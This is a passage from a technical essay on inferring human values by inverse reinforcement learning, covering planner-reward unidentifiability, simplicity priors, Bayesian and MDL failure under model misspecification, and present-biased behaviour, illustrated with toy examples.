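New environments help greatly when the observer knows the planner. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an experimenter who can choose the agent's environments. The paper assumes that the agent always acts optimally, so each observed policy gives a set of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy. Only rewards that satisfy the inequalities from every environment remain possible.

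If the experimenter can choose any rules for how states change, a logarithmic number of environments is enough to determine the reward up to its scale and an added constant. The exception is a constant reward, which fits any behaviour.

The inequalities depend on the agent choosing optimally. If the agent might choose badly, its choice of one action over another no longer implies that the chosen action is worth more. Cao and colleagues' result that two environments are typically enough also depends on knowing the planner.

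When the planner is unknown, it can respond to the environment as well as to the reward. Suppose the observer has a complete record of what Leo would do in a thousand environments. A planner that looks up the current environment in this record and returns the corresponding policy will fit all thousand when paired with a reward of zero. The intended pair with both signs reversed will also fit them all, because reversing both signs leaves the policy unchanged in each environment. The record may take many more bits to describe than a single policy, but the intended pair has to produce the same record. The observer can therefore still convert the intended pair into the zero-reward pair by adding at most c bits to the description, provided the language is c-reasonable for these larger pairs.

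The greedy pair is easier to rule out. If Leo, when unfit, watches television in one environment and exercises in another, a greedy planner with a single reward for each state and action can't reproduce both choices. The pair can fit both only if the reward can also depend on the environment. Requiring one reward for all environments therefore rules out some degenerate pairs, but not the zero-reward pair or the twin.

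*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that if two possible worlds produce the same distribution of records but have different best actions, any procedure that uses only those records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. For example, when Leo is unfit, the best action is exercise under the intended pair and television under its twin. Because the records have the same distribution in both cases, the procedure must recommend exercise with the same probability q. It is then wrong with probability 1 − q if the intended pair is true and at least q if the twin is true, so at least one of these error rates is one half or more.

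### Why simplicity helps in other no-free-lunch theorems

Armstrong and Mindermann's results are no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method does better than any other when all possible problems are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that if there are two possible labels and every way of labelling the items is equally probable, every method will on average mislabel half the items it hasn't seen. Under that assumption, we could learn nothing about the colour of tomorrow's sky from a thousand years of blue skies. The usual way around these theorems is a preference for simplicity.

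Under a simplicity prior, the rule "always blue" keeps a fixed share of the weight no matter how many days there are. A method that predicts blue after seeing only blue skies can therefore do better than chance on average. Lattimore and Hutter call the advantage they prove this way extremely weak, but it shows that the no-free-lunch result no longer holds.

The benefit can be small in other settings too. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, study how to find the highest value of an unknown function by testing one point at a time. A simplicity prior again gives some methods an advantage, but the expected number of tests still grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because some functions, such as one that is zero everywhere except at a single point, are simple to describe but hard to search.

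In practice, simplicity seems to be a good guide to many kinds of data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real-world data are far simpler than the typical data set in a no-free-lunch theorem. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in several image and tabular data sets. The compressed labels and the description of the network together were much shorter than a direct list of the labels. They conclude that a single learner with a preference for simplicity can do well on a wide range of problems.

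This is a good reason to expect a short description of Leo's policy to predict his behaviour well. But it doesn't help us divide that policy into a planner and a reward, because all the compatible pairs make the same predictions. In classification, a simple but wrong rule will mislabel some items, so an observer who sees enough of them can reject it. The zero-reward pair, by contrast, will predict all of Leo's evenings correctly, but an assistant that relies on it will have no reason to get him off the sofa.

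## Whether the intended split could be the simplest after all

A preference for short descriptions favours the degenerate pairs only if they are shorter than the intended pair, which Conjecture 9 implies. The case for the conjecture rests on three premises: human bias is intricate, people disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a short procedure for telling biases from values.

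### Reasons to expect a long description

The main evidence that the human planner is intricate is the number of biases psychologists have recorded. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention time-inconsistency, loss aversion and hundreds of others, as well as forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs. To reproduce all of this, a planner would have to specify when each bias applies and how strong it is. Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 study of learning biases from behaviour, told the podcast AXRP (2020) that specifying them all seemed "kind of rough", so he tried using deep learning to infer them instead.

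The intended pair is the one people would judge reasonable, so its length also depends on how orderly their judgements are. These may vary with culture, the person and the framing of the question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people broke a standard axiom of rational choice. Many stood by their choices after reading the case for the axiom, though an economist might call those choices errors. They also cite a study by Scopelliti and colleagues of people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves.

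They also cite work by Schuman and Ludwig on the norm of even-handedness. People asked what one side should be allowed to do may answer differently if they have just answered the same question about the other side. The change could be a framing effect that an assistant should ignore, or reflect a concern for fairness that the earlier question brought to mind. A program for the intended pair has to treat it as one or the other.

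However, the 2017 version also describes people's understanding of one another as "noisy and imperfect, but certainly not random", and notes that people often agree about which behaviour is irrational. This agreement weakens the premise about disagreement, but it could come from shared mental machinery that would take many bits to describe.

Philosophers and economists have long looked for a short recipe. One candidate is the idea that many biases are the best use of limited computing power in the environments where our ancestors lived. If so, a single principle would replace much of the list of biases, but Armstrong and Mindermann knew of no practical algorithm based on it.

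Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, assume that two options are easier to compare when their features are more alike, and when one option comes closer to being better in every respect. They use these assumptions to account for context effects, preference reversals, and people's apparent tendencies to distort probabilities and to discount the future hyperbolically. One mechanism may therefore explain four entries on the list of biases, and we don't know how much further the list could shrink.

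One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that all three premises are compatible with what he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which is that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. He did not believe the hypothesis and suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, but he objected that the arguments for Conjecture 9 did little to rule the hypothesis out.

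A chess program shows how the intended split could be the simplest. Suppose the program looks three moves ahead and picks the line that leaves it with the most valuable pieces. Its goal is to have valuable pieces, and its planner's bias is that it misses traps four moves away. There are more than 10⁴⁰ chess positions, so nobody could list its policy position by position, but the goal and planner together take perhaps a page of code.

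The zero-reward pair for this program would need a planner that always returns the program's policy. The shortest way to specify that policy is probably to write out the three-move search and the values of the pieces. We would then add instructions to ignore the reward, so the degenerate pair would contain the whole intended pair and a little more. The same is true of the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so a search through programs in order of length would reach the intended pair first.

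Leo's policy has only two entries and takes two bits to list, so any account of his hopes and failings is longer than the list itself. The hypothesis is plausible only for policies that cover a great many situations, as a whole human life does.

The intended split could be the simplest even though humans have many biases, because biases that affect behaviour also make the policy longer to describe. Suppose a bias takes 200 bits to describe and changes what someone does in a million situations. Any program that outputs the policy has to get those situations right, and the shortest way to do so may be to include the same 200 bits. The intended split could take billions of bits and still be the shortest, if every other way of producing the policy took at least as many.

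The premise about disagreement is more of a threat, since it concerns information that may not show up in the policy. Two programs could reproduce the effect of a leading question equally well, one treating the effect as an error and the other as a concern for fairness. If human judgements about such cases follow no simple pattern, the intended pair needs extra bits to match them that aren't needed to describe the policy.

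The lack of a recipe is weak evidence by comparison. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists haven't finished their task either, and that they don't work by testing every possible theory in order of length. We can believe that a shortest description exists and would be the right one even if no one has found it.

### A table of biases

Armstrong answered that the intended pair, a person's biases and preferences, contains more information than even their full policy. This is how he restates the paper's case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*.

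The 2017 version makes this precise with a function B, which compares the reward for what a person does in a state s with the highest reward available there at once:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − maxₐ R(s, a)

B is 0 in every state for the zero-reward and greedy pairs, and −1 in every state for the anti-greedy pair, so these tables take almost no bits to describe. Under Leo's intended reward, B is 0 when he is unfit, since he watches television, which gives him the most reward that evening. It is −1 when he is fit, since he exercises and forgoes the point he would get from television. B is −1 exactly where he plans well, so it isn't a list of his mistakes. It measures structure that the degenerate pairs don't have, and for a real person that structure would be intricate.

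A program for the intended pair can also output the policy and the table, with a few extra instructions. If C is the most that any of the conversions in the argument can cost, then

K(policy, table) ≤ K(intended pair) + C

The degenerate pairs take at most K(policy) + 4C bits. If the table adds more than 5C bits to the policy, the intended pair must be longer than every degenerate pair. If C is 30, this threshold is 150 bits.

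Armstrong compared the two kinds of pair to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, and the other unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. Unless the second picture follows from the first, the second file has to be larger.

Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes its conclusion. If his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward, and a few more instructions would print the table. We can't infer from the table's intricacy how many bits it adds to that program, which is the number that matters. Armstrong and Mindermann had acknowledged that a simple way to derive the table from the policy would undermine their result.

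Armstrong replied that such a route would have to be simple, so the fact that nobody has found one is evidence against it. This is some evidence against the obvious manipulations of a policy. But if Kokotajlo is right, the route is to find the shortest program for the policy and read off its planner. That is simple to state, but nobody has been in a position to try it on a person.

### Bidding for chocolate

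In *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, Armstrong imagines a bidder who values her favourite kind of chocolate at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each bid, an announcer mentions either 60 or 0, which raises or lowers her bid by €10. This is anchoring, a bias towards numbers one has just heard. If she prefers milk chocolate, she bids €50 or €30 for it, and €40 or €20 for dark.

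Someone without the anchoring bias would make the same bids if she preferred milk chocolate and got €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price near the number she had heard. Someone with the bias who preferred dark chocolate would also make them if the word "sweet", used for milk chocolate, raised her bids by €10 and the word "sour", used for dark, lowered them by €10. Armstrong counts six such combinations and concludes that picking the genuine one takes another log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6.

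Picking the genuine split out of the six takes about 2.6 bits, and a prior that ranks them by length supplies those bits. The genuine split need not be 2.6 bits longer than the others. We don't yet know whether the prior ranks it first.

New experiments might not settle the question. If the bidder could choose which number the announcer mentioned, a bidder who enjoyed naming nearby prices should choose 0, so that a low bid would satisfy her. A bidder who knew about her bias should choose the price she already meant to bid, so that the bias wouldn't change her bid. But if she chose that price, a defender of the unbiased account could add a further reward for choosing such numbers. Armstrong argues that the patched account looks clumsy only because we already assume a great deal about people, for example that they want money and can notice their own biases.

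He compares this to explaining lightning by the god Thor. A human-like mind seems a simple explanation to us because we understand minds without effort, but it would take far more code to write down than Maxwell's equations. The intended pair may seem simple for the same reason.

This is a good reason to distrust our sense of simplicity, but it doesn't show that the patched account is shorter. If the bidder has an anchoring bias, each new experiment could require another patch, while an account that includes the bias would predict the results without one. An observer could avoid the growing list of patches by assuming her reward is for doing whatever her policy prescribes. But that reward contains the policy, so its length again depends on the shortest description of the policy, which may include the anchoring bias.

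### Physical laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo objected more broadly that the argument for Conjecture 9 would work just as well against physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. We could replace any explanation of this kind with an empty universe and a law under which exactly those events happen, or with initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing. Both replacements can use the shortest explanation to generate the events, so they are at most slightly longer than it. He argued that if this doesn't make us doubt that simplicity can find the laws of physics, the parallel construction shouldn't make us doubt that it can find values.

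Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. Suppose invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the relative odds of the angel theory and general relativity, but a physicist could use either to predict an orbit. An observer who chooses the wrong account of a person's preferences also predicts everything correctly, but may then build an assistant that works against that person.

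Kokotajlo answered that scientists want to predict what will happen, but also to know what would have happened under other conditions, for example if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. They work this out by changing the conditions and keeping the laws. If the law is that the actual events happen, changing the conditions has no effect, and posting the codes appears harmless. Choosing a degenerate split can therefore be dangerous in physics too.

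The parallel is only partial, because physicists have a check that students of human values lack. The same laws operate under new conditions in every laboratory, so a law that merely lists past events fails at the next experiment. We never see one person's planner operate on different rewards, only the policy it produces from the reward she has. As in Leo's case, recording that policy in more environments doesn't change this.

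The analogy therefore weakens the inference from a degenerate pair being almost as short to the prior favouring it, but it gives little reason to think that the intended pair is the shortest.

### Many rivals of similar length

Shah thought the hypothesis unlikely for a different reason. Suppose N ways of splitting a policy are about as complex as the intended one. If the intended split is no more or less likely than the others to be the shortest, its chance of being the shortest is about 1 in N, and N is probably very large.

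Kokotajlo replied that similar length is not equal length. Any theory has countless variants that add a pointless twist, but a search for the shortest theory doesn't select them because each is longer than the original. The weights support him on this point. A twist that takes ten bits to state divides a pair's weight by 1,024, and there are at most 1,024 different ten-bit twists. If no twist's code begins with another's, Kraft's inequality implies that the total weight of all the twisted versions is no more than the weight of the original.

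But this helps only if the intended pair is the original. Other rivals may be unrelated to it, and Shah's odds apply to those. To expect the intended pair to beat them, we need a reason why the split that people find reasonable should also be the shortest. We have one for the chess program, because its programmer wrote a goal and a search, and its moves come from nothing else. Shah said he would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour in this way.

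If the intended pair isn't the shortest, the shorter ones may also include accounts that are wrong without being obviously degenerate. Armstrong's example is an almost perfectly rational person with an anti-anchoring bias, who names prices far from the number she has just heard. He expects such an account to be shorter than the genuine one, which has to describe all the other human biases as well. An observer who excluded the three degenerate pairs by hand might end up with one of these accounts.

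### What a few bits are worth

Two pairs of comparable complexity can still differ by up to c bits in either direction. A result that holds "up to a constant" can therefore prove that the degenerate pairs are strong rivals, but not which pair is simplest.

Suppose the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true and the shortest way to write the zero-reward pair is to add instructions to the intended pair. The margin between the two pairs is then the length of those instructions. The intended pair is only eight times as probable as the zero-reward pair if the instructions take 3 bits, but about a billion times as probable if they take 30. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such instructions as short to make the degenerate pairs look threatening, while Kokotajlo's search for the shortest pair is decisive only if the instructions are not too short.

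The number of rival pairs matters as well as how much longer they are. If the intended pair is 10 bits shorter than each of 5,000 unrelated rivals, it is about a thousand times as probable as any one of them, but the rivals together are nearly five times as probable as the intended pair. An observer who picks the shortest pair would be right here, but one who averages over all the pairs might not be.

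The twin with opposite values is harder to dismiss than the zero-reward pair. The hypothesis implies that the twin is no shorter than the intended pair. Kokotajlo argued that if simplicity couldn't distinguish the two, it also couldn't distinguish any scientific theory from a doubly inverted version of it. In many languages, inverting something twice takes extra instructions, so the original is slightly shorter.

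For a planner and a reward, though, it isn't clear which version is the inverted one. An economist can describe the same person as maximising a reward or as minimising a cost, where the cost is the reward with its sign changed. In the 2017 pseudo-code, the greedy and anti-greedy planners differ only in using "argmax" or "argmin", which are equally long. If we read the costs as rewards, a program that minimises them is the anti-greedy planner with the sign-changed reward. The program doesn't determine whether high numbers are good or bad for the person.

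Physics has conventions of this kind too. If we called electrons positive and protons negative, and reversed the fields to match, the equations of electromagnetism would be the same and nobody would be worse off. But an assistant that got the sign of Leo's reward wrong would keep him unfit. Even if we proved that the intended pair was among the shortest, the sign would still depend on a few bits of programming convention, unless the observer added an assumption, such as that people more often pursue what they want than avoid it.

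### The charitable hypocrite

In Kokotajlo's test case, a woman we can call Clara says she cares about the poor but donates only small amounts, mostly when others are watching, to charities that achieve little. On one account, she wants the poor to be better off, and separate excuses explain why she gives so little, gives in public and chooses ineffective charities. On the other, she wants her friends and herself to believe that she cares. With those excuses, the first account fits her behaviour as well as the second.

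Suppose each excuse takes 12 bits to describe, and the wish to seem caring takes 10 bits more than the wish to help. The account on which Clara wants to seem caring is then 26 bits shorter and 67 million times as probable. Many people would draw the same conclusion for much the same reason. Kokotajlo did not see this as a counterexample to his hypothesis. If the number of excuses leads us to conclude that Clara doesn't care, we are using something like Occam's razor to infer what she wants.

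But a person would think of both accounts. A search through all programs would also consider a Clara who wants nothing, and a Clara who wants to do exactly what she does, including choosing charities poorly. The example supports using length to choose from a shortlist made by human judgement, but it doesn't show that length could have produced that shortlist.

The method is also less convincing when applied to other people. A discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* includes the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps he wants it, or would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. The first explanation is shorter, but most of us wouldn't think that settles the question. Similarly, an observer who concludes from length alone that Clara doesn't care about the poor should also conclude that Nora doesn't care about being fit.

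A defender of simplicity could answer that the excuses need not be specific to one person. If an observer describes a thousand people together, a general account of dependence on caffeine has to appear only once. Clara's excuses may also take fewer bits. Charities differ in many respects and are hard to compare, so a planner of the kind that Shubatt and Yang propose might choose poor ones without any special excuse. That would cut the advantage of the less flattering account from 26 bits to 14, which is odds of about 16,000 to one. So which account of Clara is shorter, and by how much, depends on a theory of how other people make mistakes.

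### Evidence that would decide it

To test Conjecture 9, researchers would need a fixed language, an upper bound on c in that language, and at least a few people for whom others agreed on the intended pair. They could then compare the shortest programs they find for those people's behaviour. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis would gain support if programs built from goals and human-like errors were consistently shorter than programs with no such division, and lose support if the shortest programs contained nothing that resembled a goal. The comparison could never be final, since someone might always find a shorter program.

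Kokotajlo thought the simplest account of a person would probably have many components, and that people would disagree about which ones an assistant should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. If each of 20 components could belong to either the reward or the planner, there are about a million ways to divide them. The underlying program is the same in every case, so its length can't determine which division is right. People would first have to agree on what makes a component a value rather than a mistake.

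## What happens when no candidate model of the person is true

The guarantees for MDL and Bayesian learning assume that one of the candidates is true. Solomonoff's bound on total error, for example, becomes infinite if the observer leaves out the true hypothesis, because its prior weight is then zero. Anyone observing a real person has almost certainly left it out, since a true candidate would have to describe exactly how the person's values, beliefs and errors produce each choice.

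Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this problem with a badly chosen prior. In models with a fixed number of parameters, the prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally can't correct a wrong model.

### Certainty without a true candidate

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example with two equally wrong candidates. In a version adapted to Nora, one candidate gives television a probability of 80% each evening and the other gives it 20%, but she chooses between television and exercise by tossing a fair coin. Each evening of television adds 2 bits to the first candidate's lead, and each evening of exercise subtracts 2 bits.

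After 100 evenings, there is more than a one-in-three chance that one activity has come up on at least ten more evenings than the other. In that case, an observer who started with even odds will favour one candidate by at least a million to one, and which one depends only on chance. The typical gap between the two counts grows with the square root of the number of evenings, so a longer record tends to make the observer more confident.

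If Nora watches television on 60% of evenings, the 80% candidate is the better of the two, and the observer will eventually settle on it. But after 50 evenings, the observer still has about a 10% chance of preferring the worse one. If the 80% candidate were true, that chance would be about 0.002%.

In many models, a Bayesian observer with enough data settles on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the one that encodes the record in the fewest bits per evening. But some observers never reach that candidate, and even if they do, it may have the wrong reward.

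### A rule that wins by luck

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a case in which MDL and Bayesian learners never find the best candidate, no matter how much data they receive. The learners sort items into two classes, which could be the evenings when Nora watches television and the evenings when she exercises. Suppose the observer records an endless list of details about each evening, such as the weather or the colour of the next car to pass, and each candidate rule predicts her choice from one detail.

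The first detail matches Nora's choice on 80% of evenings, so the best rule, which uses that detail, has an error rate of 20%. Each of the other details matches her choice on all the easy evenings, which are 30% of the total, but is no better than a coin toss on the hard evenings, so the rules based on them each have an error rate of 35%.

After 10,000 evenings, about 7,000 of them hard, each of the worse rules has about a 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ chance of having been right every time. But the list is endless, so some rule among roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ will have a perfect record. Naming that rule takes about 7,000 bits, and it has no errors to encode. The best rule takes very few bits to name, but encoding its roughly 2,000 errors takes about 7,200. MDL therefore selects the rule with the perfect record, which will be wrong on 35% of future evenings.

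More data don't help, because both totals grow in proportion to the number of evenings. The lucky rule soon makes mistakes, but by then another rule further down the list has made none. When the best rule has an error rate of 20%, this construction can keep the learner's error rate at almost 36%. The same thing happens to a full Bayesian, even one who initially gives the best rule a probability of 99%.

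The learner wrongly assumes that some rule on the list is right apart from random errors, whatever the other details of the evening. On easy evenings, those details all agree and so reveal what Nora does. If one of these rules had been exactly true, a standard theorem guarantees that the Bayesian learner would have found it.

The result also depends on the prior. The proof uses priors under which naming rule number k takes little more than log₂ k bits. A prior based on Kolmogorov complexity meets this condition, since a program can contain the number k. If naming a rule took twice as many bits, the lucky rule would need 14,000 bits and MDL would pick the best rule. The construction would then work only for best rules with lower error rates, and the gap would be smaller.

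Grünwald and Langford also prove that a different way of weighing length against errors always approaches the best available error rate. It minimises a rule's error rate so far plus

√((ln(1/w) + ln m) / 2m)

where w is the rule's prior weight and m is the number of evenings. The lucky rule scores about 0 + 0.49. If the best rule takes ten bits to name, it scores about 0.20 + 0.03, so this method picks it. A preference for short rules can therefore survive a wrong model, but trading one bit of rule for one bit of data may not.

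### The same failure in ordinary regression

An endless list of details is artificial. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) look for the same failure in linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other quantities. In their main simulations, 50 quantities were available but only four mattered, and the learner had to work out how many to use. It assumed that noise was equally large at every data point, but half of the points had none, because every quantity and the outcome were exactly zero. The correct weights fit these points perfectly, so they seem harmless.

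The Bayesian learner did very well when the noise was even, but favoured models with far too many quantities when it was uneven. In the uneven case, according to the 2014 version, its average squared error was about three times the best achievable until it had seen about 100 data points. Standard alternatives for choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems.

The learner eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 available quantities than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a sign that it would never recover if the number of quantities were unlimited, though they stress that their experiments don't prove it. They also admit they chose the example to cause problems for the learner.

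The failure arises because a mixture of bad candidates can predict better than the best single candidate. Here, the mixture could represent noise that was smaller near zero than elsewhere, which no single candidate could do. After about 90 data points, the mixture had encoded the data in far fewer bits than the best candidate. If the model had been right, the probability of a lead that large would have been below one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, and an observer can use it as a sign that the model is wrong.

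Averaging over candidates is still a sound way to make forecasts when every candidate is false. If the prior gives enough weight to candidates near the best one, the mixture needs on average at most slightly more bits per observation than the best candidate. But an observer who wants to know what Nora values has to read her reward from individual candidates, and the ones with the most weight may be among the worst.

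### Giving the data less weight

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate. In terms of description length, the observer then minimises

K(h) − η log₂ P(data | h)

A learning rate η of 1 gives the usual method, and at 0 the observer learns nothing. In the example of 10,000 evenings, setting η to 0.4 lowers the best rule's total from about 7,200 bits to 2,900. The lucky rule still takes 7,000 bits to name, so the best rule has the lower total.

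The SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of learning rates, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and scores how well a single candidate, drawn at random according to the current weights, would predict the next observation. Bad candidates therefore score badly even if their combined prediction is good. In one version of the regression, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4. It needed about twice as many data points to reach the same error with uneven noise as with even noise, as we should expect when half the points carry almost no information.

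A lower rate also slows learning when the model is right. In the earlier noisy-choice example, the true hypothesis took about 150 evenings to overcome a 100-bit disadvantage, and with η at 0.4 it would take about 375. In the supplementary material to the 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that the rate SafeBayes chooses can depend on the order of the data, and that their proof that SafeBayes works holds only under restrictive conditions. Jewson adds that a single learning rate can't generally give the right amount of uncertainty about every parameter.

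A lower learning rate η helps the observer find the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Grünwald and van Ommen warn that this may not be the candidate the task requires. For inferring values, this is the main limitation. Nora's first observer assumed Boltzmann rationality and, after thirty evenings of television, put the odds against b = 2 at more than a hundred billion to one. With η at 0.4, the odds would be about 30,000 to one, but 45 more such evenings would bring them back to the original figure.

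### A present-biased person and a random-error model

Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount the future hyperbolically, giving disproportionate weight to immediate rewards. Suppose Nora has a simple form of this present bias. Each evening, she halves the value of all later rewards, in addition to applying her ordinary discount factor of 0.9. Being fit is worth b = 2 to her, and her choices are otherwise noisy in the usual way.

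When Nora exercises, she gives up 1 point of television tonight for 2 points tomorrow, which she counts as 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9 points. Her log-odds of exercising are therefore 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so she exercises on about 48% of evenings.

An observer who assumes that Nora has no present bias and makes only random errors will explain the same log-odds by setting 0.9b − 1 = −0.1, which gives b = 1. Watching television every evening is the better plan for any b below about 1.11, so the observer will advise Nora to do that. If we regard her present bias as a mistake, following that advice leaves her 8 points worse off.

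The table shows what this observer would typically conclude from records of different lengths.

| Evenings observed | 95% interval for b | Evidence for b = 1 over b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.4 to 2.4 | 1.4 bits |
| 100 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 14 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 143 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 1,431 bits |

After ten evenings, the interval still includes the true value of 2. After 100 it doesn't, and further evenings only narrow it around the wrong value. No check of fit, including hypercompression, detects the problem, because random errors with b = 1 reproduce Nora's evening choices exactly.

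The mistake can show up if Nora also makes choices in advance. Suppose someone sometimes asks her to pick tomorrow's activity tonight and holds her to it. Television and fitness are then both in the future, so her bias discounts both equally. She picks exercise 59% of the time, but the observer's model with b = 1 predicts 48%.

If half of the recorded choices are of this kind, the random-error model fits best with b at about 1.25, and the observer switches to advising exercise. If all of them are, the best-fitting b is about 1.56. The estimate never reaches 2 and depends on the mix of choices in the record, however long the record is.

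A model that allows for present bias can recover the true value from the two kinds of choice together. If β is the factor by which Nora reduces later rewards, her log-odds give two equations:

0.9βb − 1 = −0.1

0.9β(0.9b − 1) = 0.36

The only solution is b = 2 and β = 0.5. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer preferences with a planner that approximates hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate also describe work by Singh and colleagues, who allow for different attitudes to risk.

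### How wrong a model of behaviour can be

Some wrong models of the person still lead to good advice. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact conditions for this, assuming unlimited data. If an observer assumes that the person plans perfectly, and this is wrong in any way, the policies that are best under the inferred reward may not be best under the person's true reward.

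The Boltzmann model works under weaker conditions. It leads the observer to the best policies if the person takes every action at least some of the time and takes the best actions most often. Nora doesn't meet the second condition when she counts later rewards at half their value, because exercise is best but she chooses it on only 48% of evenings. If she counted them at 0.6 of their value, she would exercise on 52% of evenings, and the observer would infer b = 1.2 and correctly recommend exercise.

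With b at 1.2, this observer would still estimate that exercising every evening is worth only 0.8 points more to Nora than television, when the true difference is 8. If exercise came with a fee worth 0.5 points an evening, the observer would advise against it, although she would be 3 points better off exercising. The Boltzmann model ranks all policies correctly only if it is right about everything except the amount of noise. The maximum-entropy model has the same limitation.

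### Small errors about patience or the environment

These conditions assume that the observer knows the person's discount factor and how states change. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under any of the standard models, an error in either one removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward. The paper suggests that a reward inferred from nearly correct estimates would presumably lead to similar policies, but leaves this case for later work.

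Potential shaping shows that even a tiny error can do great harm. Suppose the true discount factor is γ and the observer assumes γ̂. The observer can't distinguish between rewards that differ by γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which we can rewrite as

γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (γ − γ̂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is harmless because it is potential shaping with the true discount factor. The last term is a real change to the reward for reaching s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, γ̂ is 0.89, and the potential is 200 for being fit and 0 for being unfit. The last term then subtracts 2 points each evening Nora exercises. An assistant that used this reward with the correct discount factor would tell her to watch television, even if she had no present bias and b was 2.

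If the error were 0.001, a potential of 2,000 would have the same effect, so no error is too small to matter. The observer could limit potentials to between 0 and 10, so that an error of 0.01 changes the reward by at most 0.1 points an evening. But that limit is an extra assumption about Nora's reward, and her behaviour can't confirm it.

Errors about how states change can be just as harmful when the reward depends on an action's outcome, as it does on the slippery grid. Suppose the observer believes that exercise makes Nora fit half the time, when it actually works 51% of the time. If the reward is 100 points when exercise works and −100 when it doesn't, the observer calculates an average of 0 points an evening, but the true average is 2.

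These results are troubling because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one a person used.

### Better models of people, and wider ones

Experiments confirm that the behavioural model matters. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested IRL with many models of human behaviour from psychology. Skalse and Abate report that wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduced those errors. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that the consequences can be catastrophic when an observer is wrong about which options a person has. For example, if Nora's gym has closed and the observer doesn't know, every evening she spends at home looks like a choice not to go.

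Under the usual measure of how badly a candidate model fits, a single event to which the model assigned almost no probability can outweigh a long record of good predictions. Recent work in statistics offers other measures, and Jewson reviews methods that limit the influence of such events. If the model is true, many of these methods find the same parameters as the usual one, although they need somewhat more data. If the model is false, they can find different parameters from the same data. An observer with no true model of Nora would then have to decide which kinds of misfit matter most, and that choice could affect the observer's conclusions about her values.

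A wider class of candidates is more likely to include the truth. For forecasting, its main drawback is that it needs more data and computation. For inferring values, it also allows more rewards to fit the behaviour. As with unknown patience or beliefs, the observer can learn only the product βb from Nora's choices for the same evening. Those choices fit b = 1 with no bias (β = 1) and b = 2 with later rewards at half their value (β = 1/2) equally well. A prior based on length will tend to favour the account with no bias, because it takes one fewer number to state.

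Choices that Nora makes in advance can distinguish these accounts, but only if the observer assumes that she plans the same way when she makes them. If the observer allows that she may also like to seem disciplined when she signs up for something, b is undetermined again.

Grünwald and Langford describe a milder version of this problem in classification. Adding every mixture of the existing candidates would let a Bayesian learner converge, but it might converge to a mixture that makes more errors than the best single rule.

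The widest class contains every planner, including Nora's, but it also brings back the degenerate planner-reward pairs. The observer then has to exclude or penalise some planners that fit her behaviour perfectly. If one of those is her real planner, the observer may become as certain of the wrong reward as the observer whose models left out present bias.

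## How the answer depends on the description language and on computing limits

An observer who penalises planners by their length has to choose a language in which to measure it, and there is no agreed standard. The observer also has to find the shortest programs in that language, which no algorithm can do in general.

### What a change of language can do

Changing the description language changes lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) lists possible lengths of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language, for Conway's Game of Life, a simple set of rules for updating a grid of cells. The shortest and longest differ by 720 bits, which changes the prior weight by a factor of about 10²¹⁷.

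Nora's observer would need about three years of evenings to make up a 720-bit handicap at the rate in the earlier noisy-choice example. If the rival accounts always predict the same choices, the observer can never make up even a 20-bit handicap.

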